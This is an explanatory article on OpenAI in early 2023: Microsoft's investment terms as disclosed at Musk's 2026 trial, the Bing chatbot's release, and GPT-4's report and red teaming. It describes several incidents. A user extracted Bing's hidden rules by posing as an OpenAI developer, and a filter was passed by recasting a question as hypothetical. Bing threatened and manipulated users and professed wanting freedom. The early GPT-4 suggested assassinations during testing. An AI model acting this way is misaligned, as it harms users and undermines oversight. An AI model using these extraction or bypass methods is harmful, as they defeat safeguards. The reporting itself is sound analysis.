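# OpenAI from January to March 2023: the Microsoft investment, the plan for AGI and GPT-4

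## Microsoft's $10 billion investment, January 2023

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its February 2023 plan used the term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, while its older charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people.

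Building such systems cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a capped-profit company, whose investors could earn only up to a set limit. The nonprofit's board governed the company, and profits above the limit were to go to the nonprofit. Altman became the company's chief executive. Musk had left the nonprofit's board in 2018.

OpenAI is best known for its language models. A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, that learns from a vast amount of text which words are likely to come next. This is enough for it to translate, summarize and write. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could do this but often failed to produce what a user wanted. One remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the model give more answers like the ones they prefer.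 Kahn (2023) reported in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that an OpenAI team began building a chatbot this way in early 2022. Early testers did not know what to talk to it about, and OpenAI nearly dropped it. The company released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and more than a million people used it within five days. By August 2022, OpenAI had also finished training a stronger model, GPT-4, which the public had not yet seen.

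### What the companies announced and what the press reported

On January 23, 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar" investment, after investments in 2019 and 2021. Neither company gave a figure. OpenAI (2023) wrote that Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, would remain the exclusive cloud provider for all of OpenAI's research and products. It also wrote that it was still a capped-profit company governed by the nonprofit, and that this structure let it raise money without giving up its beliefs about sharing benefits and putting safety first. Microsoft confirmed the cloud exclusivity in its own announcement but did not mention the profit cap or the nonprofit.

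GeekWire reported at the time that Microsoft had judged the investment immaterial to its business, which allowed it to keep the terms private under US securities rules. Microsoft had not announced its $2 billion investment of 2021 at all. Outsiders' knowledge of the deal in 2023 came from leaks.

*It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* (Bass, 2023) put Microsoft's investment at $10 billion over several years, citing a person familiar with the talks. Much of it would come as Azure computing rather than cash, and Microsoft would receive nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until it recovered its investment, up to a fixed cap. The news site Semafor later reported that only a fraction of the $10 billion had reached OpenAI as cash, according to TechRadar's *Most of Microsoft's $10bn investment in OpenAI has gone on cloud*.

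Press accounts disagree on how the two companies would split the profits. Two weeks before the announcement, Fortune (2023) repeated Semafor's report that Microsoft would take 75 percent of profits until it had recovered its money and would then hold 49 percent of the company, with 49 percent for other investors and 2 percent for the nonprofit. A day later, Fortune (2023) described documents its reporters had seen, in which some early investors recovered their principal first, Microsoft then drew 75 percent, and every investor's profits were capped, Microsoft's at $92 billion. Kahn (2023), in *Who's getting the better deal in Microsoft's $10 billion tie-up*, added that Microsoft's share would then fall to 49 percent until it had earned $92 billion, after which its shares would revert to the nonprofit. Bass's source may have skipped the 75 percent stage. The larger difference is whether Microsoft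 would keep its 49 percent permanently or eventually give it up.

Based on the percentages in the documents, OpenAI would have had to earn about $17 billion in profit before Microsoft recovered its $13 billion, and roughly $179 billion before Microsoft received a total of $92 billion. OpenAI's projections for 2022 showed revenue of under $30 million and costs of about $544 million. Even with growth assumptions he called hugely optimistic, Kahn expected the payments to take a decade.

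### The terms disclosed in court

Musk sued in August 2024. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the charity to which he had given about $38 million, and Microsoft of helping them. The case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. On May 11 Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about a memo that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had sent to the company's board in January 2023.

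According to the memo, Microsoft's $13 billion investment entitled it to receive $92 billion before further profits went to the nonprofit. This total, called the target redemption amount, would grow by 20 percent a year from 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) presented the $92 billion as a new disclosure, though Fortune had published the figure more than three years earlier. Those early reports did not mention the annual growth.

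The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had already broken the figure into its parts in a pretrial ruling of January 2026, available as FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*:

| Investment | Amount | Most Microsoft could redeem | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |
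| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | about 7.1 |

These sums suggest that Microsoft could receive at most $92 billion in total. Kahn had interpreted that figure as profit on top of the $13 billion, which would make the total $105 billion.

How fast the ceiling rose depends on which amount grew by 20 percent a year. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that the growth applied to the whole $92 billion, with a further adjustment for inflation. Without that adjustment, the ceiling would have doubled in about 3.8 years (log 2 / log 1.2), passing $184 billion before the end of 2028. The court's order applies the growth only to the $60 billion from 2023, in which case the total would take about 5.1 years to double.

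David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk on May 7 that OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay every holder's target redemption amount. Microsoft's $92 billion was 33.5 percent of that total. The nonprofit's target was $6.08 billion, or 2.2 percent, which left about $177 billion, or 64 percent, for the other investors and employees.

The $6.08 billion was the nonprofit's return on intellectual property that the parties had valued at $60.8 million. That multiple of 100 was far higher than Microsoft's, so the nonprofit's share was small because the starting value was low. Yet according to the order on FindLaw, the nonprofit had moved substantially all of its intellectual property and all of its employees into the for-profit arm after 2019. Musk's gifts alone came to more than half of $60.8 million. At the same multiple, a valuation ten times higher would have given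 the nonprofit $60.8 billion, about as much as Microsoft got for its $10 billion.

The 2023 agreement also let Microsoft place 20 engineers inside OpenAI during the first three years. OpenAI had about 300 staff at the time. Nadella acknowledged that one in ten engineers at OpenAI would be a Microsoft employee, Luciano-Adams reported. Piedmont Exedra, covering the same testimony, understood the ratio to apply later, entitling Microsoft to one employee for every ten of OpenAI's. Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board, but it had something close to a veto. GeekWire found in an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019 that changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners and any merger needed the approval of investors who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent of it.

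### Microsoft's access to AGI

Molo also told the court that the 2023 terms had extended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology to include AGI. Most other accounts contradict this. Under the 2019 agreement, OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's rights to new technology by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI, a provision meant to prevent one for-profit company from controlling such an important technology. Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial that Microsoft had no stake in post-AGI technology under the initial agreements and acquired one only in 2025. When OpenAI (2025) announced that later agreement, it wrote that Microsoft's rights "now" included models developed after AGI, which suggests that they had not included them before.

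The test for ending Microsoft's exclusive rights changed in 2023. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, relaying The Information, described a new definition called "sufficient AGI". The rights would end only once OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits owed to investors. Microsoft had to approve the method of making that determination, so the nonprofit's board could no longer decide the matter alone. The Information had earlier put the maximum profits at about $100 billion, according to Willison (2026) in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI could thus have built something that met its charter's definition of AGI and still have owed Microsoft exclusive rights to it, which may be all Molo meant. One anonymous source went further and told The Information that Microsoft would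 get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, AGI or not, according to The Decoder. On balance, the evidence favors a narrower reading than Molo's, in which the 2023 terms made the cutoff much harder to reach and the 2025 agreement gave Microsoft the models beyond it.

### A plan older than ChatGPT

Trial evidence suggests that the $10 billion investment originated before ChatGPT's launch, though it was announced less than eight weeks afterward. In April 2022, as Microsoft was preparing to put $10 billion more into OpenAI, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had taken the operating system for its personal computer from a young Microsoft in the early 1980s, and Microsoft later outgrew IBM. Nadella testified that investing in OpenAI was a "one-way door", GeekWire reported. Microsoft could not build two supercomputers,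 one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it was taking scarce machines from its own AI teams and becoming heavily dependent on OpenAI's research.

OpenAI was working towards the deal as well. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in her notes for 2022 that the goal people inside the company cited most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft needed to see this figure to justify its next investment, of up to $10 billion. According to GeekWire, negotiations began in the summer of 2022. In February of that year, Altman had shared with Microsoft a plan to restructure OpenAI, partly to take formal control away from the nonprofit. OpenAI did not carry out the plan then, and the January 2023 announcement, which gave an assurance that the nonprofit still governed, did not mention the plan.

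### Whether the cap protected the mission

OpenAI presented the cap as a safeguard in January 2023, and it appealed to the cap and the nonprofit again in its AGI plan a month later. The cap was insurance against one extreme outcome. If AGI turned out to be as valuable as OpenAI expected, an ordinary investor would own an enormous part of the world's wealth, while a capped investor would collect a fixed sum and leave the rest to a charity. Kahn made a similar point about Microsoft in January 2023, saying the deal would be a bad one for the company only if OpenAI reached AGI before its competitors, paid off the whole amount quickly and was then free.

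In a 2019 email to Nadella and others, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She added that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft's real money would come from Azure, where no cap applied. At trial, Nadella listed payments for Azure as one of three sources of income from the partnership. Microsoft could also sell products built on OpenAI's models, and by the time of the announcement it was preparing to put GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing.

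The 20 percent growth weakened the safeguard further. If it applied to whatever part of the $92 billion remained unpaid, the ceiling would have risen by $18.4 billion in the first year. At a 49 percent share, OpenAI would have needed profits of almost $38 billion that year to stop Microsoft's claim from growing. If only the $60 billion grew, it would have needed about $24 billion. If OpenAI took a long time to become very profitable, the nonprofit might never have collected the remainder.

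The limit on final returns did not relieve the pressure to earn them. Former employees told Kahn that Microsoft's first investment had pushed OpenAI towards products and language models at the expense of other research. Sutskever, then chief scientist, granted that the partnership had created an expectation of useful products but denied that safety had suffered. Brockman argued that the partnership kept OpenAI less commercial, since Microsoft already had the thousands of salespeople OpenAI would otherwise have had to hire. His point about the sales force is fair, but his argument fits less well with the revenue target of 2022, or with the texts of mid-January 2023 in which Altman asked Nadella when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT and Nadella answered that sooner was best. An investor that can earn up to seven times its stake, and has received nothing yet, wants growth as much as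 any other investor. Until that limit was reached, any protection from commercial pressure had to come from the nonprofit's board.

### The arguments at trial and the verdict

In his opening statement, Musk's lawyer Molo accepted that the founders had settled on a for-profit arm that would support the nonprofit, with terms that kept investors from making "infinite profit". But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted him as saying that the later Microsoft deal was "a horse of a completely different color". In closing, he argued that Microsoft's $13 billion had enabled Altman and Brockman to enrich themselves, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

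Schizer testified that a nonprofit may take on profit-seeking partners but must ensure that the value it creates funds the nonprofit sufficiently and does not just make other people rich. He asked whether Microsoft's contribution was really 15 times as important as the nonprofit's, and pointed out that the annual increases would come out of the profits left for the nonprofit after everyone else had received their targets. Local News Matters reported that OpenAI called three experts to rebut him.

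Schizer's 2.2 percent is a share of only the first $275 billion, and the nonprofit was to receive everything after that. At OpenAI's 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the remainder would have been $577 billion, well above the roughly $200 billion at which OpenAI's representatives valued the nonprofit's actual stake that year. The comparison is loose because investors paid the 2026 price for shares that had no cap, and because the yearly increases would have reduced the remainder. It still suggests that the remainder was the nonprofit's most valuable asset under the 2023 terms, which makes Schizer's complaint about the 20 percent growth stronger than his complaint about the 2.2 percent.

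When Molo remarked that $92 billion was "not bad", Nadella stressed the risk, telling him he should write "92", "zero" or "negative". He said that nobody else had been willing to back the laboratory and that Microsoft had spent heavily on computing beyond the $13 billion. His argument has some merit. Leaving aside the growth clause and the delay, a $13 billion investment with a possible payment of $92 billion breaks even if the chance of receiving it is about one in seven, and in 2022 a reasonable investor could have thought OpenAI's chances were worse than that. But besides the possible payment, Microsoft had the license to OpenAI's technology whether or not OpenAI ever made a profit, and much of the investment took the form of computing on Microsoft's own cloud.

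He also credited the partnership with creating one of the largest nonprofits in the world. Under cross-examination, he acknowledged that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, and of no grants it had made or research it had produced.

On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, outside a three-year limit. Musk had argued that he could not have discovered the wrong until 2023, when the $10 billion deal became public. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the verdict was advisory, but that the judge agreed with it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

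The cap ended in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Microsoft took about 27 percent of the new company, with no limit on its return, and the nonprofit took 26 percent. Amendments in April 2026 made Microsoft's license non-exclusive and set a total limit on the revenue OpenAI shares with it. They also said payments would run through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

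## The Bing chatbot built on GPT-4, February 2023

On February 7, 2023, two weeks after announcing its investment in OpenAI, Microsoft presented a new version of Bing with a chatbot that could search the web and summarize what it found. Altman spoke at the event. Microsoft said the chatbot ran on a new OpenAI model, more powerful than the one behind ChatGPT, but did not name it, and some outsiders guessed that it was GPT-4. People had to join a waiting list to use the chatbot, and Microsoft began letting them in over the following week.

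### What users found

On February 15, Willison (2023) collected the early reports about the chatbot in *Bing*. The launch demonstration had contained errors, including made-up figures in a summary of the clothing company Gap's finances.

Users also got the chatbot's hidden instructions. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, claimed to be an OpenAI developer and asked for "the full Sydney document". The chatbot printed a long list of rules that called it Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it, and one of the rules was not to disclose that name. The list was probably genuine. Language models often make things up, but several other people got essentially the same text by other methods.

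Von Hagen then asked what Bing knew about him, and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. The chatbot called him a potential threat and answered, "My rules are more important than not harming you". It added, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first".

On February 12, 2023, another user asked the chatbot where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The film had opened in December 2022, but the chatbot replied that it was not out yet, and then that the year was still 2022. When the user kept correcting it, the chatbot suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and later wrote, "You have not been a good user". It then told the user to apologize, stop arguing or start again "with a better attitude", and threatened to end the conversation otherwise.

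The best-known conversation took place on the evening of February 14, when Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, chatted with Bing for two hours. He asked the chatbot to describe its "shadow self", Carl Jung's idea of the part of a personality that people hide, with as little filtering as possible. It said it was tired of its rules and wrote, "I want to be free". Later it told Roose it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The newspaper published the conversation on February 16.

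### Microsoft's explanation and the five-turn limit

In a blog post a week after the launch, Microsoft blamed long conversations, writing that chats of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or provoke answers in the wrong tone. It added that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Jordi Ribas, the vice president in charge of search, repeated on February 21 that very long chats could "confuse the underlying chat model". By then Microsoft had limited each chat to five turns, as Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported. The chatbot also began to decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney.

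The explanation fits Roose's conversation well. He first mentioned the shadow self in his fifteenth message, and a five-turn limit would have cut him off just after he asked to see the rules. But the explanation does not fit von Hagen's conversation, because the threatening reply was probably the chatbot's first answer in that chat. It opened with "Hello, this is Bing", a greeting that the hidden rules allowed only at the start of a conversation.

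On March 14, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on it.

### How a chatbot like Bing's works

A chatbot of this kind starts from a base model, which is trained only to continue whatever text it is given, including a quarrel.

Further training turns a language model into an assistant. Developers can give the model sample dialogues to imitate and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Imitation alone trains the model on many good replies, whereas RLHF also lets raters mark down the hostile replies the model itself produces.

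The company running a chatbot puts hidden instructions before the user's first message. Bing's instructions contained nearly 40 rules, which required the chatbot to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging" and allowed it up to three web searches per turn. The software adds the search results to the same text, so the model receives the instructions, the results, the user's messages and its own earlier replies together and predicts what comes next.

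A separate filter checks the output. Roose saw it act when he asked what destructive acts the shadow self might enjoy. The chatbot wrote a list that included hacking and propaganda, but a stock refusal then replaced it. He asked again, stressing that the question was hypothetical, and got a similar list that stayed on the screen.

The reply to von Hagen drew on most of these parts. The chatbot had searched for his name and found his tweets about the leaked rules. It called the rules "confidential and permanent", a phrase copied from the rules themselves, and also took from them its promise to answer harmful requests with a disclaimer or a harmless substitute. But no rule required it to treat a user as an enemy or to rank its rules above his safety. That behavior most likely came from training.

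### Rival explanations

Willison suspected that the further training was the cause, since ChatGPT had been public since November without producing anything like this. He guessed that Microsoft had skipped RLHF and relied on written instructions instead. The instructions are weak evidence for this, because a company can use both. A fuller version of the explanation is that Microsoft may have taken an early GPT-4 and hurriedly trained it on sample dialogues, perhaps including some from its older chatbots. The model would then have learned to sound like a chatty assistant without being trained not to argue.

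Two later findings favor this account. Microsoft confirmed in March that the model was GPT-4. Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses* then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without more training. It is still unclear whether Microsoft left out RLHF altogether or just did too little of it.

Others suspected that the model's size was to blame. If a larger model is better at sustaining a character and pursuing an argument, its faults may also be harder to train away. Fortune (2023) cited earlier OpenAI research in which people often preferred the answers of smaller models with better training data to those of larger, more capable ones, and asked why Microsoft had not used a smaller, better-behaved model. Size cannot be the whole cause, because the GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March, after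 months of the company's own safety training, produced no comparable wave of threats. A larger model may still need more such training than Microsoft had time for.

A third view attributes much of the chatbot's behavior to the conversation. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) compares the chatbot to an improvising actor, who accepts whatever a partner proposes and builds on it. The hidden instructions set up a cheerful assistant, and Roose then proposed a dark hidden self. When the filter inserted a refusal, the model continued as if the refusal were its own output, producing a character reluctant to go on. As Roose wrote more, the refusal became a smaller part of the text and the dark character returned.

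This is a convincing account of how Roose's conversation developed. McGregor went further and argued that the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of human speech on the internet could explain every reply in it. But those three together could explain almost any reply, including a polite one. ChatGPT also continued whatever conversation it was given, but its conversations about cinema times did not normally end with an ultimatum. The most likely explanation is that the chatbot was playing along with Roose, and that poor further training made such replies easy to provoke.

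### Who was responsible for the release

Microsoft made the decision to launch. Mikhail Parakhin, its chief executive for advertising and web services, helped run the project. Nadella described the competitive purpose at the launch, telling an interviewer that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance.

OpenAI supplied the model and helped to test it. In a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn, Microsoft said the two companies had red-teamed the model extensively, trying to make it misbehave so that they could reduce its faults before release. Microsoft also said the chatbot itself had gone through many rounds of tests, some by people who weren't trying to make it misbehave. Either these tests missed the chatbot's hostility or Microsoft judged it tolerable in a limited preview.

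Microsoft's executives defended the preview as the only way to learn. Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, told Axios in February, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab" (NYU Stern, *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab" (Mollman, 2023, *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*).

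But a member of the public had already discovered them. On November 23, 2022, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the chatbot turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resemble those of February.

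Another forum user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Semafor reported that the customer service representative did not seem to know what the bot was and asked whether this was a Bing issue. In February Parakhin tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", and later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Microsoft could learn from the preview only if somebody read the complaints, and in India nobody with the power to act on them seems to have read them.

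Microsoft replied that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had been testing in India since late 2020. If Gupta was talking to an earlier model, two different models produced much the same insults, which would suggest that Microsoft had carried something over from one to the other, such as training dialogues or instructions. If the model was GPT-4, Microsoft had given the public access to OpenAI's unreleased model months before the launch.

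### The Deployment Safety Board and the disputed test in India

The companies had a joint body, the Deployment Safety Board, to decide on such releases. Microsoft wrote in its summit paper that they had established the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release. Their staff documented the risks and tests for the board. Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through this review.

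Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, gave a different account that June in a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider release.

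When the report appeared, Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. His mention of a predecessor seems somewhat inconsistent with the summit paper, but the companies may have set up the process in 2021 and given the board its final form later.

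Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and later worked on its AGI readiness team, contradicted the denial in sworn testimony in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit. She said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she thought OpenAI needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were low, so that people would follow the process once models became dangerous.

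Kokotajlo was passing on what others had told him, and Campbell may have heard it from the same colleagues, so their accounts may not be independent. But the dates fit, since Microsoft has said that OpenAI shared the new model with it in the summer of 2022, before Gupta's complaint. Campbell's sworn testimony carries more weight than a spokesman's statement to a newspaper. Microsoft probably did test GPT-4 in India without prior approval, although the evidence does not establish that Gupta's own conversation was with GPT-4.

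### What OpenAI's board was told

The Deployment Safety Board was separate from the nonprofit's board of directors, which had final authority over OpenAI and depended largely on Altman for information. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. According to the summary, Altman also did not tell the directors about Microsoft's unapproved test in India.

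The enhancements are a more serious matter for Altman personally than the test in India. He told the directors himself that the safety board had approved all three enhancements, whereas his silence about the test counts against him only if he knew of it. He may have made an honest mistake about the approvals, but the directors could not have caught it without checking the safety board's records themselves.

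Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a similar problem in a video deposition played at the 2026 trial. She testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board, according to AInauten's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. Toner said in her own deposition that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, the reporter Elizabeth Lopatto wrote from the courtroom. This suggests that they were at least somewhat slapdash when the board reviewed GPT-4.

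TechCrunch counted the India deployment among the warning signs that led the directors to fire Altman in November 2023, a decision they reversed within days. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified that the board did not have "a high degree of confidence at all" in the information it received. She added that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT either.

OpenAI replied publicly to Kokotajlo and the other critics in 2024 in general terms, with a spokesperson, Lindsey Held, saying the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems". At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that building AGI probably required significant funding, and that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than the approach of Musk's company, xAI.

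## GPT-4: the tests, the report and the release, March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name on March 14, 2023, five weeks after Microsoft put it into Bing. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of ChatGPT, could use it that day, and developers could join a waiting list to build products on it. The model could take images as well as text, but at first the public could give it only text.

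### What OpenAI disclosed and withheld

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) came out the same day. It is about 100 pages long and includes a system card, a document describing a model's risks, testing and safeguards. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and that it had been trained on public and licensed data before RLHF was applied. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, the computing used in training, how it had assembled the data, and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". In 2020 it had published GPT-3's size, 175 billion adjustable values.

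Mollman (2023) collected the objections in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*. Ben Schmidt of the data-mapping company Nomic AI complained that OpenAI was disclosing nothing about what was in its training set. Walid Magdy, a fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, suggested that OpenAI rename itself ClosedAI.

Sutskever defended the decision in an interview with The Verge. He said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that giving AGI away made no sense if it was going to be extremely powerful, and that it would one day be easy to do great harm with such models. But he acknowledged that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He did not reply when The Verge asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the training data. Mollman suggested legal liability as another possible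 motive for the decision.

Sutskever's argument works best against publishing the model itself. A description of the training data would not have let anyone rebuild GPT-4, but it would have helped outsiders judge the test results. OpenAI found that a minority of the exam questions were in GPT-4's training data, so it scored each exam with and without those questions and reported the lower result. It also found that it had accidentally included parts of a benchmark called BIG-bench in the training data, so it left that benchmark out of the reported results. These precautions were sensible, but nobody without the data could repeat the checks. OpenAI did plan to share further details with some third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

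OpenAI remained secretive after GPT-4. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues reviewed the public documents on the company's models in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) and found that it shared less technical detail about the newer ones, even as people put them to more uses.

### Predicting performance from smaller models

One piece of research that OpenAI did describe was a way to forecast how well a large model would perform before paying for the whole training run. It trained small models by the same methods, measured their loss, a number that is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text, and fitted a curve:

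L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing used in training and L(C) is the final loss. The constants a, b and c come from fitting the curve to the small models. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as computing grows. If b were −0.1, for example, ten times as much computing would cut that term by about a fifth. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of computing removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. OpenAI did not publish the three values.

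The small models used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after the main run began, without using partial results, and tested it on internal code that was not in the training data. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy.

A loss figure does not reveal what a model can do, so OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems in Python. This time the smaller models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing. For a group of problems P, the fitted relationship was

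−E_P[log(pass rate(C))] = αC^(−k)

The left side is the average, over the problems, of the negative logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. It is zero when every attempt succeeds. On the right, α and k are positive constants, so the average falls towards zero as computing grows. OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems because small models solve them too rarely for a reliable estimate, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published forecast, for the third-easiest group, was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems.

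OpenAI argued that such forecasts matter for safety because a developer who knows roughly what a model will be able to do can decide in advance how to train, test and release it. The evidence from GPT-4 supports only part of this argument. The researchers could not forecast some abilities. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was a good decision when its outcome suggests the opposite, but GPT-4 reversed the trend by doing far better. Neither of the two successful forecasts concerned a dangerous ability such as running a scam, and OpenAI made both after training had started. It said it planned to register future predictions before large training runs began.

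### Exam results and the bar exam claim

GPT-4 was a large improvement on GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. It scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers, while GPT-3.5 scored 213. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4 percent right and GPT-3.5 got 70.0 percent. GPT-4 also scored 19 percentage points higher on OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy. But progress was uneven. Both models got 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, and both ranked below the 5th percentile in competitive programming.

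GPT-4's bar exam score of 298, a pass, became its best-known test result because OpenAI placed it around the top 10 percent of test takers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that this ranking matched February sittings in Illinois, where many candidates were repeating the exam after failing it in July. He found that the same score fell below the 69th percentile among July candidates. Among people who had passed, he estimated that GPT-4 stood at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

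### Red teaming

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to red-team GPT-4 in August 2022, the month it finished training the model. More than 50 took part, from fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk and education. The *GPT-4 System Card* compares the version OpenAI released with an early version that had been trained to follow instructions but given few safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its choice of experts probably favored risks that academics and AI companies were already concerned about.

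One tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools, including a literature search and a check of suppliers' catalogs. Starting from a leukemia drug, the system found alternative compounds for sale, and the tester ordered one. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the compound arrived at the tester's home. Testers who asked about weapons found that GPT-4 could save hours compared with a search engine. But its answers were often too vague to use, and the testers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances.

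Nathan Labenz, another of the testers, later described his experience in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* When he played a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the early model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Late in the project, OpenAI provided a "safety" version that it expected to refuse all unsafe requests, but it did not refuse when he asked how to kill the most people possible. Labenz still told OpenAI that he supported the launch, because he thought the good would far outweigh the harm.

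### Safety training and its side effects

After ordinary RLHF, the early model sometimes gave advice on committing crimes and sometimes refused harmless requests, such as a question about where to buy cheap cigarettes. OpenAI blamed the instructions it had given its human raters, which did not cover enough cases.

Its main remedy was the rule-based reward model, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI prompted to act as a classifier. The classifier received an answer, usually with the user's request, and used a set of rules written by a person to sort the answer into a category, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe and useful reply. During RLHF, the model in training received an extra reward for refusing requests that OpenAI knew to be harmful and for answering ones it knew to be safe. To teach the difference, OpenAI also had its models rewrite harmful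 requests into harmless ones that looked as similar as possible.

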